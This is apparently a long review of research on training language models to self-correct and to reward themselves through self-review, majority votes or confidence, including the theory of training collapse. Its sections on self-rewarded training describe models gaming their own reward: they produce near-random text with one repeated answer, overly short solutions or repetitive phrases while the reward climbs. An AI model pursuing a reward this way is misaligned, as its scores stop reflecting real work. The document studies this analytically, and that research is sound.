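*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method in which a model attempts each problem twice and earns a reward for correct answers. A model trained this way could learn to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. SCoRe therefore begins with a training phase that makes this less likely, then adds a bonus to the reward when the second attempt improves on the first. Kumar and colleagues applied the method to two Google models, Gemini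 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the trained model's second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than its first. The untrained model's second attempt was about 11 points less accurate than its first, so training improved the effect of revision by 15.6 points. Most of this improvement came from learning when to leave an answer unchanged. The rate of right answers spoiled by revision fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the repair rate for wrong answers rose from 9.5% to 14.5%.

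The mistakes in the training data also have to be the model's own. Kumar and colleagues compared SCoRe with supervised training on prepared pairs of wrong and right solutions. In programming, the supervised training worked nearly as well as SCoRe for repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but it made the model worse than it was before training at revising programs it had just written.

*Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) introduces ExIT, a training method meant to let models keep improving their answers over many revisions without the computation needed to train on long chains of them. ExIT stores the model's earlier attempts and uses each one as a new exercise in which the model tries to improve it. It selects an attempt more often if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails when starting from it, and it occasionally prompts the model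 for a substantially different approach. The reward for a revision is proportional to how much it improves the score, and is zero if it makes the answer worse.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, revised its answers to new mathematics problems 16 times. Without additional training, it scored 17.4% after the final revision, slightly below its first attempt. After ordinary GRPO training on 1,280 problems, it scored 18.7%, with revision contributing 1.1 points. After ExIT training, it scored 20.4%, with revision contributing 2.0 points. The chains used in ExIT training averaged fewer than two revisions, so the model's learned ability to revise carried over to much longer chains than it had practised on.

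These gains are small for the effort. Sixteen revisions produce 17 answers per problem, and the comparison with GRPO doesn't show whether a vote among 17 separate answers would have done better. Revision did not meaningfully improve any method's results on the 2025 AIME. ExIT's reward may partly explain this, because a revision that makes a right answer wrong gets the same reward as one that leaves it unchanged. SCoRe's largest improvement had been in avoiding changes from right answers to wrong ones.

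### Training a model to judge

Researchers can also reward a model for judging solutions correctly, rather than for revising them well. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models to judge their own solutions. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program uses the reference answer to label each one right or wrong. The researchers then select equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that the model can't score well by always giving the same verdict. The model reads each selected solution and earns a reward if its verdict matches the label, but it earns nothing for solving the problems.

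Even so, it solved problems about as well as a model trained on solving for the same number of steps. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests. The last two columns show how often each model judged another model's solutions correctly.

| Model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
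| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The 7B model trained as a judge also used about a quarter as many tokens in its solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model checking its work only when something is likely to be wrong. To test the idea, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly written solutions and asked the models to continue them. Models trained to judge recovered from these mistakes more often than models trained to solve.

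They conclude that learning to judge improves solving, while learning to solve does not improve judging. The 7B results support only the first claim. Before training, this model judged 64.5% of solutions correctly, and training it to solve problems raised that figure almost as much as training it to judge. For the 1.5B model, training to solve was a low standard of comparison, because it raised the score of a vote among 32 answers on MATH500, a subset of MATH, only from 52.2% to 54.2%.

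A judge can also help choose among answers. Chen, Wang et al. compared a plain majority vote among 32 answers with a vote that also took the model's verdicts into account. For the 1.5B model trained to judge, the verdicts raised the score from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on a set of olympiad problems. They made no difference on Minerva, a test of quantitative problems, where the same model's verdicts had lowered the score from 14.3% to 10.7% before training. Judging 32 answers also takes extra computation, which could instead be used to generate more answers for a plain vote.

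Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best. The smallest model averaged 22.7%, compared with 20.2% when trained only to solve problems, and the largest averaged 40.3%, compared with 38.9%.

### Learning from a better-informed version of itself

A reward for correct verdicts teaches a model whether a solution is wrong, but not where. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get around this by giving the reviewer the reference solution during training. A model that can't find the flaw in an argument can often find it by comparing the argument with a correct one. They train the model to write the same review without that help:

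1. The model writes a solution to a problem.
2. A student copy of the model reviews the solution, seeing only the problem and the solution.
3. A teacher copy also sees the reference solution. At each point in the student's review, it supplies the probabilities it would give to the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and adds a reward for a correct verdict.

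On new problems, the trained reviewer works without a reference. It either approves the solution or returns it with criticism for the writer to try again, for up to 20 rounds.

Wu and Raghunathan tested whether Qwen3-8B could improve its answers by reviewing them, using mathematics problems it solved less than a fifth of the time and a harder set it had failed in all 32 attempts. On the easier set, accuracy reached 20.6% when the untrained model reviewed its own work and 27.4% with a trained reviewer. On the harder set, the trained reviewer raised accuracy to 5.5%, about twice what the untrained model achieved. Rewarding the reviewer for correct verdicts alone helped only slightly.

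The difference was far larger in science, where accuracy on the hardest questions was 1.5% without review, 2.1% with untrained self-review and 21.0% with the trained reviewer.

However, the choice of problems made success easier. A model that is right less than 20% of the time benefits from revision as long as c is more than a quarter of w, and a model that is almost never right has almost no correct answers to spoil. A reviewer could do well on such problems largely by being willing to reject solutions. But Wu and Raghunathan found that the content of the criticism also helped. They replaced the reviewer's verdicts with true ones and tested the less difficult set. Compared with stating only that the solution was wrong, adding the untrained model's criticism raised accuracy by 5.2 points, and the trained reviewer's criticism added another 3.2.

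They also compared 20 revisions with 21 independent solutions, using equal compute, where the reviewer picked one solution it approved. Revision did better for the original model and for one trained to use criticism, but worse for a model trained only to get its first answer right. This is a harder test than comparing revision with a single answer, but it doesn't show whether revision beats plain voting.

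Finally, they used the trained reviewer to improve the writer. They took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further on problems where it received criticism and revised its work. The reward depended on whether the final answer matched the reference. Afterwards, the model's scores on first attempts, without a reviewer, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier set and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder one. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training brought no gain.

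In a variant of this experiment, the model wrote its own criticism without seeing a reference solution. Across both sets of problems, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, close to the 31.2% it reached with the specially trained reviewer. After 20 rounds of revision, the gap was wider, with 39.4% for self-criticism and 43.3% for the trained reviewer. Of these training experiments, this one comes closest to a model improving through its own review, but a program still checked every final answer against the reference before giving a reward.

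## Whether further rounds add ability or concentrate existing answers

A score that rises for several rounds is compatible with all three views, so finding out what later rounds do requires looking at how training changes a model's answers. The majority-vote reward is a good place to start because a short calculation shows how repeated training on it should change the model's answers to a single problem.

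### What a majority vote does to one problem

Suppose a fraction p of a model's solutions to a problem ends in its most frequent answer. Reinforcement learning can maximize the reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the current model. For a fixed reward, the optimum multiplies each solution's current probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

With a majority-vote reward, the favoured solutions gain a factor of e^(1/β), and the others keep a factor of 1. Dividing by the new total gives the idealised update that He and colleagues derive:

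new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and p = 0.60, the numerator is 1.63 and the denominator is 2.03, so the first update raises p to 0.80. A second update raises it to 0.92 and a third to 0.97.

The formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so the model's accuracy falls if the favoured answer is wrong and the other 40% of solutions are right. The table also shows the average accuracy for an invented test of ten problems, in which the favoured answer is right on seven and wrong on three.

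| | Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the favoured answer is right | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| Accuracy if the favoured answer is wrong | 40% | 20% | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| Average over the ten problems | 54% | 62% | 67% | 69% | 70% |

The average score rises by 8 points, then 5, then 2, and it can't pass 70%, the score the original model would get by majority vote without any training. Sharpening would therefore produce several rounds of shrinking gains.

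He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 under two assumptions. The most frequent answer among the samples must stay the same throughout training, and each update must cover at least a minimum share of the distance to the ideal value in the formula. Real training takes one small step towards that value instead of reaching it. In the limit, the model always gives the answer that was most frequent at the start. The solutions that lead to this answer keep their relative probabilities, so if a flawed argument for it was twice as common as a sound one, it remains twice as common.

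To test the assumptions, they trained a model separately on each of four problems, drawing 1,024 samples for each vote. The most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the samples, kept its lead throughout, and had more than 98% after 50 steps. An answer can therefore take over even if it starts with a small share of the samples, as long as every other answer has a smaller share.

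The assumption that the favourite answer stays the same is less reliable in ordinary runs, which draw eight samples. If a wrong answer has a probability of 60% and the right one 40%, the right answer wins a vote of eight about 17% of the time and ties another 23%. The default runs also omit the drift penalty, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its speed.

### Training on one problem at a time

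He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500. They rewarded the model for its confidence, measured as the average log-probability of the tokens in a solution. They then checked the model's answer when it always chose the most likely next token.

On 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its answer was right. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

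The two corrections fit Huang and colleagues' idea of hidden knowledge. On both problems, choosing the most likely token at each step led to a wrong answer, but the complete solution with the highest confidence was usually right. Training moved the model towards a solution that already had high confidence. On the problem where the answer became wrong, the highest-confidence solution alternated between right and wrong.

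In a further test, they trained the model on six problems, again one at a time, for which its highest-rated solution was mostly wrong. The training reinforced these mistakes, but the model began to answer two other problems correctly. This shows that an update on one problem can change the favoured answer on another, which the theorem doesn't allow for. However, both test problems had already gone from wrong to right in the earlier experiment. The model's confidence was a good guide to the correct answer on both, so these results can't show what would happen on problems where it isn't.

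Stronger evidence comes from training on a whole test. If every problem behaved as the theorem describes, a trained model could not beat the original model's majority vote, but He and colleagues found that it could. They used a majority-vote reward to train two Qwen2.5-Math models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without giving them the answers, then tested them on the same problems. The 7B model reached a pass@1 of 68.1%, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote among 1,024 of the original model's samples. For the 1.5B model, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%.

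The 7B model's 17-point advantage is about five problems. Training must have changed the model's favoured answer on several of them, presumably because it learned from the other problems. He and colleagues conclude that the training improved the model's ability to solve problems and did not just make it more consistent. But a vote is easier to beat than pass@k, and the original model's 1,024 samples may have included the right answers to those five problems.

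The size of the effect is also uncertain. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of training with the same 7B model and found only a limited gain when they compared majority votes before and after.

### Rise and collapse

Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model on larger sets of problems, using a vote among 32 solutions to each, and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. With two of the training sets, MATH and older AIME problems, it did about as well as a model trained with the true answers. With DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, its scores rose at a similar pace for 400 to 600 steps and then fell. Its peak score was 75% of the final score of the model trained with true answers. Scores fell similarly when training on MATH continued for more than two passes through the problems.

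As the scores fell, the reward jumped. The model had started writing nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

The theorem doesn't predict this collapse. In the theorem, the model keeps a separate most likely answer for each problem, so its average score on those problems levels off. But a model that gives the same answer to every problem also gets the full reward, because its samples always agree. Since the same parameters produce all the answers, repeating one answer can be easier to learn than solving thousands of problems. Sharpening explains why the gains shrink, but the collapse also involves this shortcut.

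He et al. compared five self-assigned rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Early in training, the majority-vote reward matched or beat a reward based on the true answers on three competition tests. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The other rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | What earns more | How performance declined |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most frequent final answer | Gradually |
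| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradually |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Answers became too short |
| Average log-probability | High confidence in the tokens chosen | Text became repetitive |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Text became repetitive |

The answers are short because a solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which favors short solutions. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.00003. Averaging over the tokens removes this advantage, but then the model can raise its score by repeating phrases that are easy for it to predict.

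Changing the training settings mostly affected how soon the model collapsed. With the majority vote, it collapsed within 180 steps when it drew 32 samples per problem and within 220 steps when it drew 16, but with eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. More samples make the vote a more reliable estimate of the model's most likely answer, so training concentrates the model's outputs on that answer faster. A small drift penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. In the most stable setting that He and colleagues found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

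They describe eventual collapse as inevitable, but some of their own runs did not collapse. Runs that used self-certainty as the reward stayed stable in several settings, although they brought little improvement. Rewards for a 1.5B model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed more than 80% accurate throughout training, while the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. The stable runs might have collapsed with more training. Still, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that collapse is common with these rewards.

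The differences between models fit the sharpening view, in which the outcome depends on the model's initial confidence. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from separate training with correct answers.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers began to fall. This worked well, and 1% of DAPO was enough for the set, but it relies on an external check. Another was to train on the easiest third of DAPO, which they could select without true answers by choosing the problems where the vote was most one-sided. Over three passes, this delayed collapse and raised scores to about the level reached by training on all of DAPO with true answers.

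The remaining method took all the votes once, from the original model, and never updated them. Training stayed stable, and scores were comparable to those of the version that took a new vote at every step. If further rounds add ability, an improved model should cast more accurate votes and so learn more from them. In this comparison, however, the new votes brought no clear benefit and made training less stable.

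### A reviewer that checks the arithmetic

Votes and confidence are indirect ways of judging an answer. He et al. also tested a reward based on the model's own verdicts. They trained on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and tested on 1,000. Countdown is like the Game of 24 but with varying targets.

With this reward, two small Qwen3 base models reached higher accuracy than with a confidence reward, and they did not collapse. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the models found wrong answers that they accepted on review. The rewards then recovered and continued to match the truth more than half the time, while the models' true accuracy kept rising.

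The model may avoid collapse on Countdown because agreement among its answers is not enough to earn a reward. A wrong expression gives the wrong total however often the model writes it, and one answer can't solve every puzzle because each has its own numbers and target. The model could still earn a high reward if it began to approve wrong expressions, but review errors did not come to dominate in this run.

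The reviewer also had a good deal of help from its instructions, which set out the whole check: confirm that the expression uses each number exactly once, look for forbidden symbols, calculate the result and compare it with the target. The 1.7B base model learned successfully with only one of the two sets of instructions that He and colleagues tried, the one that told it not to look for its own solution. An instruction-tuned version of the model improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

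In a closed loop, it matters whether the model can run a check whose result doesn't depend on which answers it tends to favor. Countdown is close to ideal, while a logic puzzle takes more reasoning to check.

### Three rounds on Knights and Knaves

Qi and colleagues ran the loop for up to three rounds on Knights and Knaves, and compared the model's own verdicts with true labels. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 4B. Training used puzzles with two or three people unless noted. Self-review results with more than one stage are for the best of four thresholds in the final stage.

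| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round of self-review | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two rounds | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| Three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Self-review on 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| One round with true labels | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
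| One round of self-review, then one with true labels | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |
| True labels on 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

The first round of self-review brought most of the improvement, and it helped with larger puzzles as well as those of the size used in training. The later gains are less certain. Accuracy after the third round ranged from 40.4% to 44.1%, depending on the threshold for accepting a solution. With the default threshold of 60% in every round, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.3%, then fell to 42.5%. The standard deviations were around two points, so the third round may have added nothing. Someone running a truly closed loop also couldn't use test scores to choose the best threshold, because calculating those scores requires the answers.

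The gap between self-review and true labels depends on which runs we compare. After one round each, it is 5.9 points. Three rounds of self-review come within 2.5 points of one round with true labels. If the true-label training also gets a second stage, the best result from self-review alone is 8.5 points behind. Qi and colleagues' estimate of 8 to 13 points uses true-label training with this second stage as its standard.

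After one round of self-review, a second round on the same puzzles raised the model's score from 40.7% to 43.3% with its own verdicts and to 53.2% with true labels. The model therefore still had plenty to learn from the puzzles, but its own verdicts weren't accurate enough for it to learn much more.

These verdicts had improved after the first round of training. Qi and colleagues tested the reviewer on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. Before training, it approved 52% of the right ones and 42% of the wrong ones. After one round, it approved 62% and 18%. By the earlier odds formula, filtering would multiply the odds that a solution is right by 1.2 before training and by 3.4 afterwards. This supports the climbing view's premise that training can produce a better reviewer, but the second round added only 2.6 points, compared with 9.7 in the first. One possible reason is that the reviewer couldn't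 detect most of the remaining errors, as expected under the grounding view.

Moving from easier to harder puzzles helped a little. Training on puzzles with two or three people and then on those with four or five gave a score of 44.8%, compared with 41.1% when all sizes were mixed from the start. But the same order also raised the score from 48.8% to 53.3% when training used true labels, so its benefit isn't specific to self-review.

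### Larger and smaller models

Gemma 3 12B came closest to matching the result of true-label training. Self-review with the optional revision step raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round with true labels. However, the true-label run only sorted the model's first attempts, while the self-review run also trained on rewritten solutions. True labels combined with revision might have done better, so this doesn't show that the 12B model's verdicts were nearly as good as true ones. Without revision, self-review reached between 47.5% and 51.1%, depending on the threshold.

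Revision helped the 4B model less, raising its accuracy to 42.2%. In a sample of 100 solutions, a single revision corrected 27 of the 41 wrong ones and spoiled 12 of the 59 right ones, giving a repair rate c of 66% and a spoiling rate w of 20%. Their ratio was 3.2, above the 1.4 needed for accuracy to rise.

The loop failed with Gemma 3 1B, which started at 7.8%. Three of the four thresholds made it worse and the best gave 8.4%, while revision left it at 7.8%. True labels raised it to 12.5%, so it could learn from the puzzles. The main problem was that its reviewer could barely tell right solutions from wrong ones, approving 32% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. When revising, the model spoiled nearly as many right answers as it corrected wrong ones.

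Size is only part of the explanation, because Qi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is larger than Gemma 3 4B. Self-review raised its accuracy from 17.3% to 19.4%, with or without revision, while true labels raised it to 30.6%. Self-review therefore achieved about 16% of the gain from true labels, compared with more than 60% for Gemma 3 4B after one round.

### What a flat pass@32 can show

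Qi and colleagues measured pass@32 to find out whether the loop made new problems solvable. For Gemma 3 4B, pass@32 hardly changed over three rounds.

| | Before | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, pass@1 | 31.0% | 40.7% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| Knights and Knaves, pass@32 | 78.0% | 77.4% | 78.2% | 78.8% |
| MATH500, pass@1 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| MATH500, pass@32 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.0% |

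They conclude that self-review mainly makes the model better at producing solutions already within its reach. The figures fit this conclusion but are a weak test of it. On Knights and Knaves, 32 random guesses per puzzle would score about 60%, averaged over puzzles with two to eight people, so guessing could account for much of the 78%. Guessing is much less of a problem on MATH500, but the original model already solved nearly 94% of those problems within 32 attempts, leaving little room to improve.

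The comparison also lacks a pass@32 score for training with true labels. If that score were flat too, the result would more likely reflect this kind of preference training, or the tests, than self-review. Scores for puzzles with six to eight people, where guessing helps least, would be a better test.

### Problems without a checkable answer

Gains were smaller when Qi and colleagues trained on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, whose problems include proofs and open-ended science questions.

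| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2% → 89.0% | 90.2% → 90.6% |
| MATH500 | 75.8% → 77.4% | 73.5% → 76.0% |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7% → 55.1% | 49.7% → 51.5% |
| Word problems with tables | 84.5% → 87.4% | 91.9% → 92.3% |
| Knights and Knaves | 31.0% → 33.2% | 18.1% → 17.6% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the reviewer has trouble telling sound reasoning from plausible mistakes when a problem allows many kinds of answer. The small gains might also reflect a mismatch between the training problems and the tests, or both problems together. They acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, since there were no true labels for a comparison run. Increasing the training pairs from 20,000 to 40,000 didn't clearly help, and it slightly lowered two of the scores.

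### From 16 digits to 100

Some loops do take a model far beyond its starting point. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a tiny model from scratch to add numbers written in reverse, with the last digit first. The model had 14 million parameters, compared with 4 billion in Gemma 3 4B. It went through these steps:

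1. The model trains on 2 million correct sums with numbers of up to 16 digits.
2. It answers 50,000 new sums with numbers one digit longer than before.
3. It trains on its own answers together with all the earlier data.
4. The process repeats with numbers one digit longer.

The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although nobody had given it correct answers for numbers longer than 16 digits. In similar experiments, it started with strings of up to 10 digits and learned to copy or reverse strings of more than 120.

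This looks like compounding rather than sharpening by the earlier test of whether a trained model exceeds what the original could reach with many samples. Lee and colleagues did not report pass@k for the starting model, but it very probably could not have found the right answer to a 100-digit sum in any practical number of attempts. There are so many possible answers that random guessing would almost never find the right one, and standard models usually fail on problems much longer than those they trained on.

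However, the 2 million correct examples came from outside the loop and stayed in the training data for addition in every round, so the model kept practising the right method. Lee and colleagues also set how quickly the problems became harder, and found that the loop could fail without a carefully controlled schedule.

The addition task made it easier to build on earlier rounds. Adding 17-digit numbers takes the same steps as adding 16-digit ones, with one more repetition, so the model could answer most of the new sums correctly before training on them. If each round introduced errors into 1% of the answers and no later round corrected them, only 43% would be right after the 84 rounds it takes to go from 16 digits to 100. At 0.1% per round, 92% would be right. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Gemma 3 4B solved only 45% of puzzles with four or five people after training on smaller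 ones, so further progress depended on a reviewer that could tell right solutions from wrong ones.

The addition and copying experiments involved no review, since the model trained on every answer it wrote. They therefore show that a model can extend a skill by training on its own output, but not that it can do so by judging that output. For multiplication and for finding the shortest path through a maze, training on unfiltered answers failed because errors accumulated. Training succeeded when Lee and colleagues filtered the answers by length and by majority vote. On a single problem, a majority vote can only select an answer the model already gives, but here training on the selected answers also prepared the model to attempt harder problems in the next round.

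## What changes when the review covers many problems

The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately, so it gives no reason for the number of training problems to matter. In practice, that number can determine whether a model collapses. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random samples of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO. Every run had 600 updates, each using 32 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. In repeats with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

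With 32 problems, the share of truly correct answers stayed high, even though the model settled on one answer to each and the majority-vote reward rose to nearly 1. One might expect the small set to do worse than a large one, because repetition gives the model far more opportunity to entrench its mistakes. In 600 updates it visits problems 19,200 times, seeing each of 32 problems 600 times but each of 16,384 problems only about once.

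He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's answers to those problems but not its general behaviour. They measured how far the trained model's probabilities had moved from the original's. After 600 updates the distance was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the greater distance could be a result of the model's collapse rather than its cause.

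In practice, this finding means that someone who wants a model to solve a particular set of problems can train it on them without knowing the answers. He and colleagues did this with 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, an American mathematics competition. Training stayed stable, and scores rose both on those problems and on the 2024 AIME, which was not used in training.

### Improvement from wrongly labelled problems

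They then trained on a small set of problems where nearly all the votes were wrong. To build it, they sampled 64 solutions to each DAPO problem and chose 32 problems where the most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. Training used votes among eight new samples. One or two of these votes matched the true answer at a few early steps, but none did after step 100. Even so, the model did not collapse, and its scores rose on both the AIME and the AMC.

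This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiments on single problems because the tests were whole competitions, rather than two problems on which the model's confidence was already a good guide. The model can't have learned correct answers from the 32 problems, so it must have learned something that helps on other problems. Its reasoning may have become more consistent, or it may only have learned to finish its solutions and put the answer in the right place. A run with random rewards on the same problems would help separate these explanations.

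Both results depend on the problems sharing one set of parameters.

### How a common push grows

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Peize Ding explains the effect of the training set's size as a race between two processes. The model becomes more settled on its most likely answer to each problem, while a push common to all the problems drives it towards giving them all the same answer.

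Ding's mathematical model gives every problem two possible answers, which we can call yes and no. The log-odds of yes on problem i, meaning the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, are:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects all the problems, with a strength set by λ. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for short answers, a certain format or a particular number.

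Suppose the reward comes from a vote among three samples. If p is the probability of yes, the average push towards yes in one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning is:

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

A negative value is a push towards "no". The push is zero when the answers are tied at 50%. It grows until the more likely answer has a probability of 79%, then shrinks because there is less left to gain.

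A model might begin by favouring yes on half its problems and no on the other half, each with a probability of 62%, so that the pushes on v cancel. If chance then shifts v slightly, adding 0.1 to the log-odds of yes on every problem, the model favours yes at 65% on the first half and no at 60% on the second. The pushes now have sizes 0.067 and 0.047, so they no longer cancel. The difference moves v further towards yes, which widens the gap again.

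If the favourites start at 88% instead, the same shift moves v back, because the push is 0.076 on problems where yes is the favourite and 0.084 on those where no is. A common push therefore grows while the answers are undecided and fades once most of them have settled.

Problems stay undecided for longer when there are more of them. The parameter uᵢ changes only when training visits problem i, but v changes at every update. Each problem gets frequent visits and settles quickly in a set of 32, but settles slowly in a set of thousands, where the common push still grows at the same pace. In He and colleagues' runs, 600 updates gave each problem 600 visits in the smallest set and about 38 in the set of 512.

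### The critical number of problems

Ding derives an approximate number of problems above which the common push wins:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

- N_c is the critical number of problems.
- δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance in the common push.
- λ is the strength with which the common parameter affects each problem.
- G measures how much room the push has to grow before the problems settle. It equals ln(F\*/F(a)), where F(a) is the push at the start and F\* is its largest value, about 0.096.
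- The initial confidence a is the log-odds of each problem's favourite answer at the start of training.

For a = 0.5, the favourite answer has a probability of 62% and F(a) is about 0.058, so G is about 0.51. The imbalance δ is hard to measure directly. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in when the product λ²NG reached about 2.6, which corresponds to the common push growing about 13-fold. With 2.6 in place of ln(1/δ) and λ = 0.1:

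N_c ≈ 2.6 / (0.1² × 0.51) ≈ 510

Simulations with these settings put the threshold at 536. The formula also gives the growth of the common push for other numbers of problems.

| Number of problems | Growth of the common push |
|---|---|
| 128 | 1.9-fold |
| 512 | 14-fold |
| 2,048 | more than 30,000-fold |

The last figure is only theoretical, since every problem would have switched to the same answer long before.

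The theory's threshold is close to the one He and colleagues observed, but this isn't evidence for the theory, because the value of λ was chosen as an illustration and not measured from their model. When Ding varied λ between 0.28 and 0.035 in the simulations, the threshold ranged from 60 to 5,750 problems. The theory is more useful for predicting what raises or lowers the threshold than for predicting its value.

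The simulated threshold depended heavily on initial confidence. It was 189 problems when favourite answers started at 54%, and 8,740 when they started at 75%. When all favourites started above 79%, no answers switched, even in runs ten times as long. This may help explain why training on the easiest third of DAPO delayed collapse for Shafayat and colleagues, who chose the problems with the most one-sided votes.

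The simulations and experiments agree less clearly on the number of samples per vote. In the simulations, taking more samples per vote raised the threshold, from about 540 problems with three samples to 1,557 with sixteen. In He and colleagues' experiments, it made the model collapse sooner. The two results may be compatible because the experiments used about 17,000 problems, probably far above any threshold, and measured how soon the model collapsed rather than whether it would.

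Reviewing more problems need not be dangerous. Learning from one problem can also make a model more confident in its existing answers to others, whatever those answers are. Ding calls this a protective coupling because it helps the model settle on answers to all the problems before the common push takes over. In the simulations with λ = 0.1, a protective coupling half as strong prevented collapse at every size tested, up to 32,768 problems.

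### A test on a small network

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The model received six digits and had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. Ding trained it briefly on correct labels, then on majority votes alone.

One version of the network started at 82% accuracy. As expected, none of its six runs collapsed with 16 training problems, and all six did with 512 or more. The collapsed networks gave the same answer to every input, so their accuracy fell to 50%.

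Ding then removed the common push. The modified network processed the digits in their original order and with the first three and last three swapped, then subtracted one result from the other, so any change that moved both results equally cancelled out. None of 168 runs with this network collapsed. When Ding added an artificial common parameter with a strong effect, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. These results are good evidence that a common push can cause collapse, at least in a network of this kind.

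Predicting which networks would collapse was harder. Ding measured each network before training and used a simulation to predict the outcome. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network that should have been nearly immune collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The predictions were off partly because training changes how strongly the problems affect one another, which the theory treats as fixed. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the role of a common push in He and colleagues' experiments remains a hypothesis.

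Ding tried to prevent collapse by adding a reward for balancing yes and no answers across the batch. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to about 50%. It had learned an arbitrary rule that divided the inputs evenly. Checking only for repeated answers would have missed this form of collapse.

### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Training on majority votes often works even though mistakes can spread this way. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why by looking at all the problems in a batch together.

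An update makes a small change to each parameter, so we can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each problem in a batch contributes an arrow, and the model moves along their sum. If the vote on a problem is wrong, that problem contributes the wrong arrow, and its error is the difference between this arrow and the one the true label would have given. The combined effect of these errors on the update depends on whether they point the same way.

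The length of a sum of B arrows depends on how well they line up:

length² = B × s² × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

Here s is the typical length of one arrow and ρ measures how well the arrows align with one another on average. The length of their sum grows with the square root of B if ρ is zero, because most of the arrows cancel, and eventually grows in proportion to B if ρ is above zero.

The table compares the combined error in a batch with the combined true-label update, assuming that half the problems have wrong votes, each error is as long as a typical true-label arrow, and the true-label arrows have a ρ of 0.02.

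| Problems in the batch | Error relative to true update, if errors are unrelated | Error relative to true update, if errors also have ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62% | 66% |
| 256 | 29% | 54% |
| 4,096 | 8% | 50% |

In a large batch of problems, unrelated errors almost cancel out even though half the votes are wrong, but errors in the same direction remain however large the batch is.

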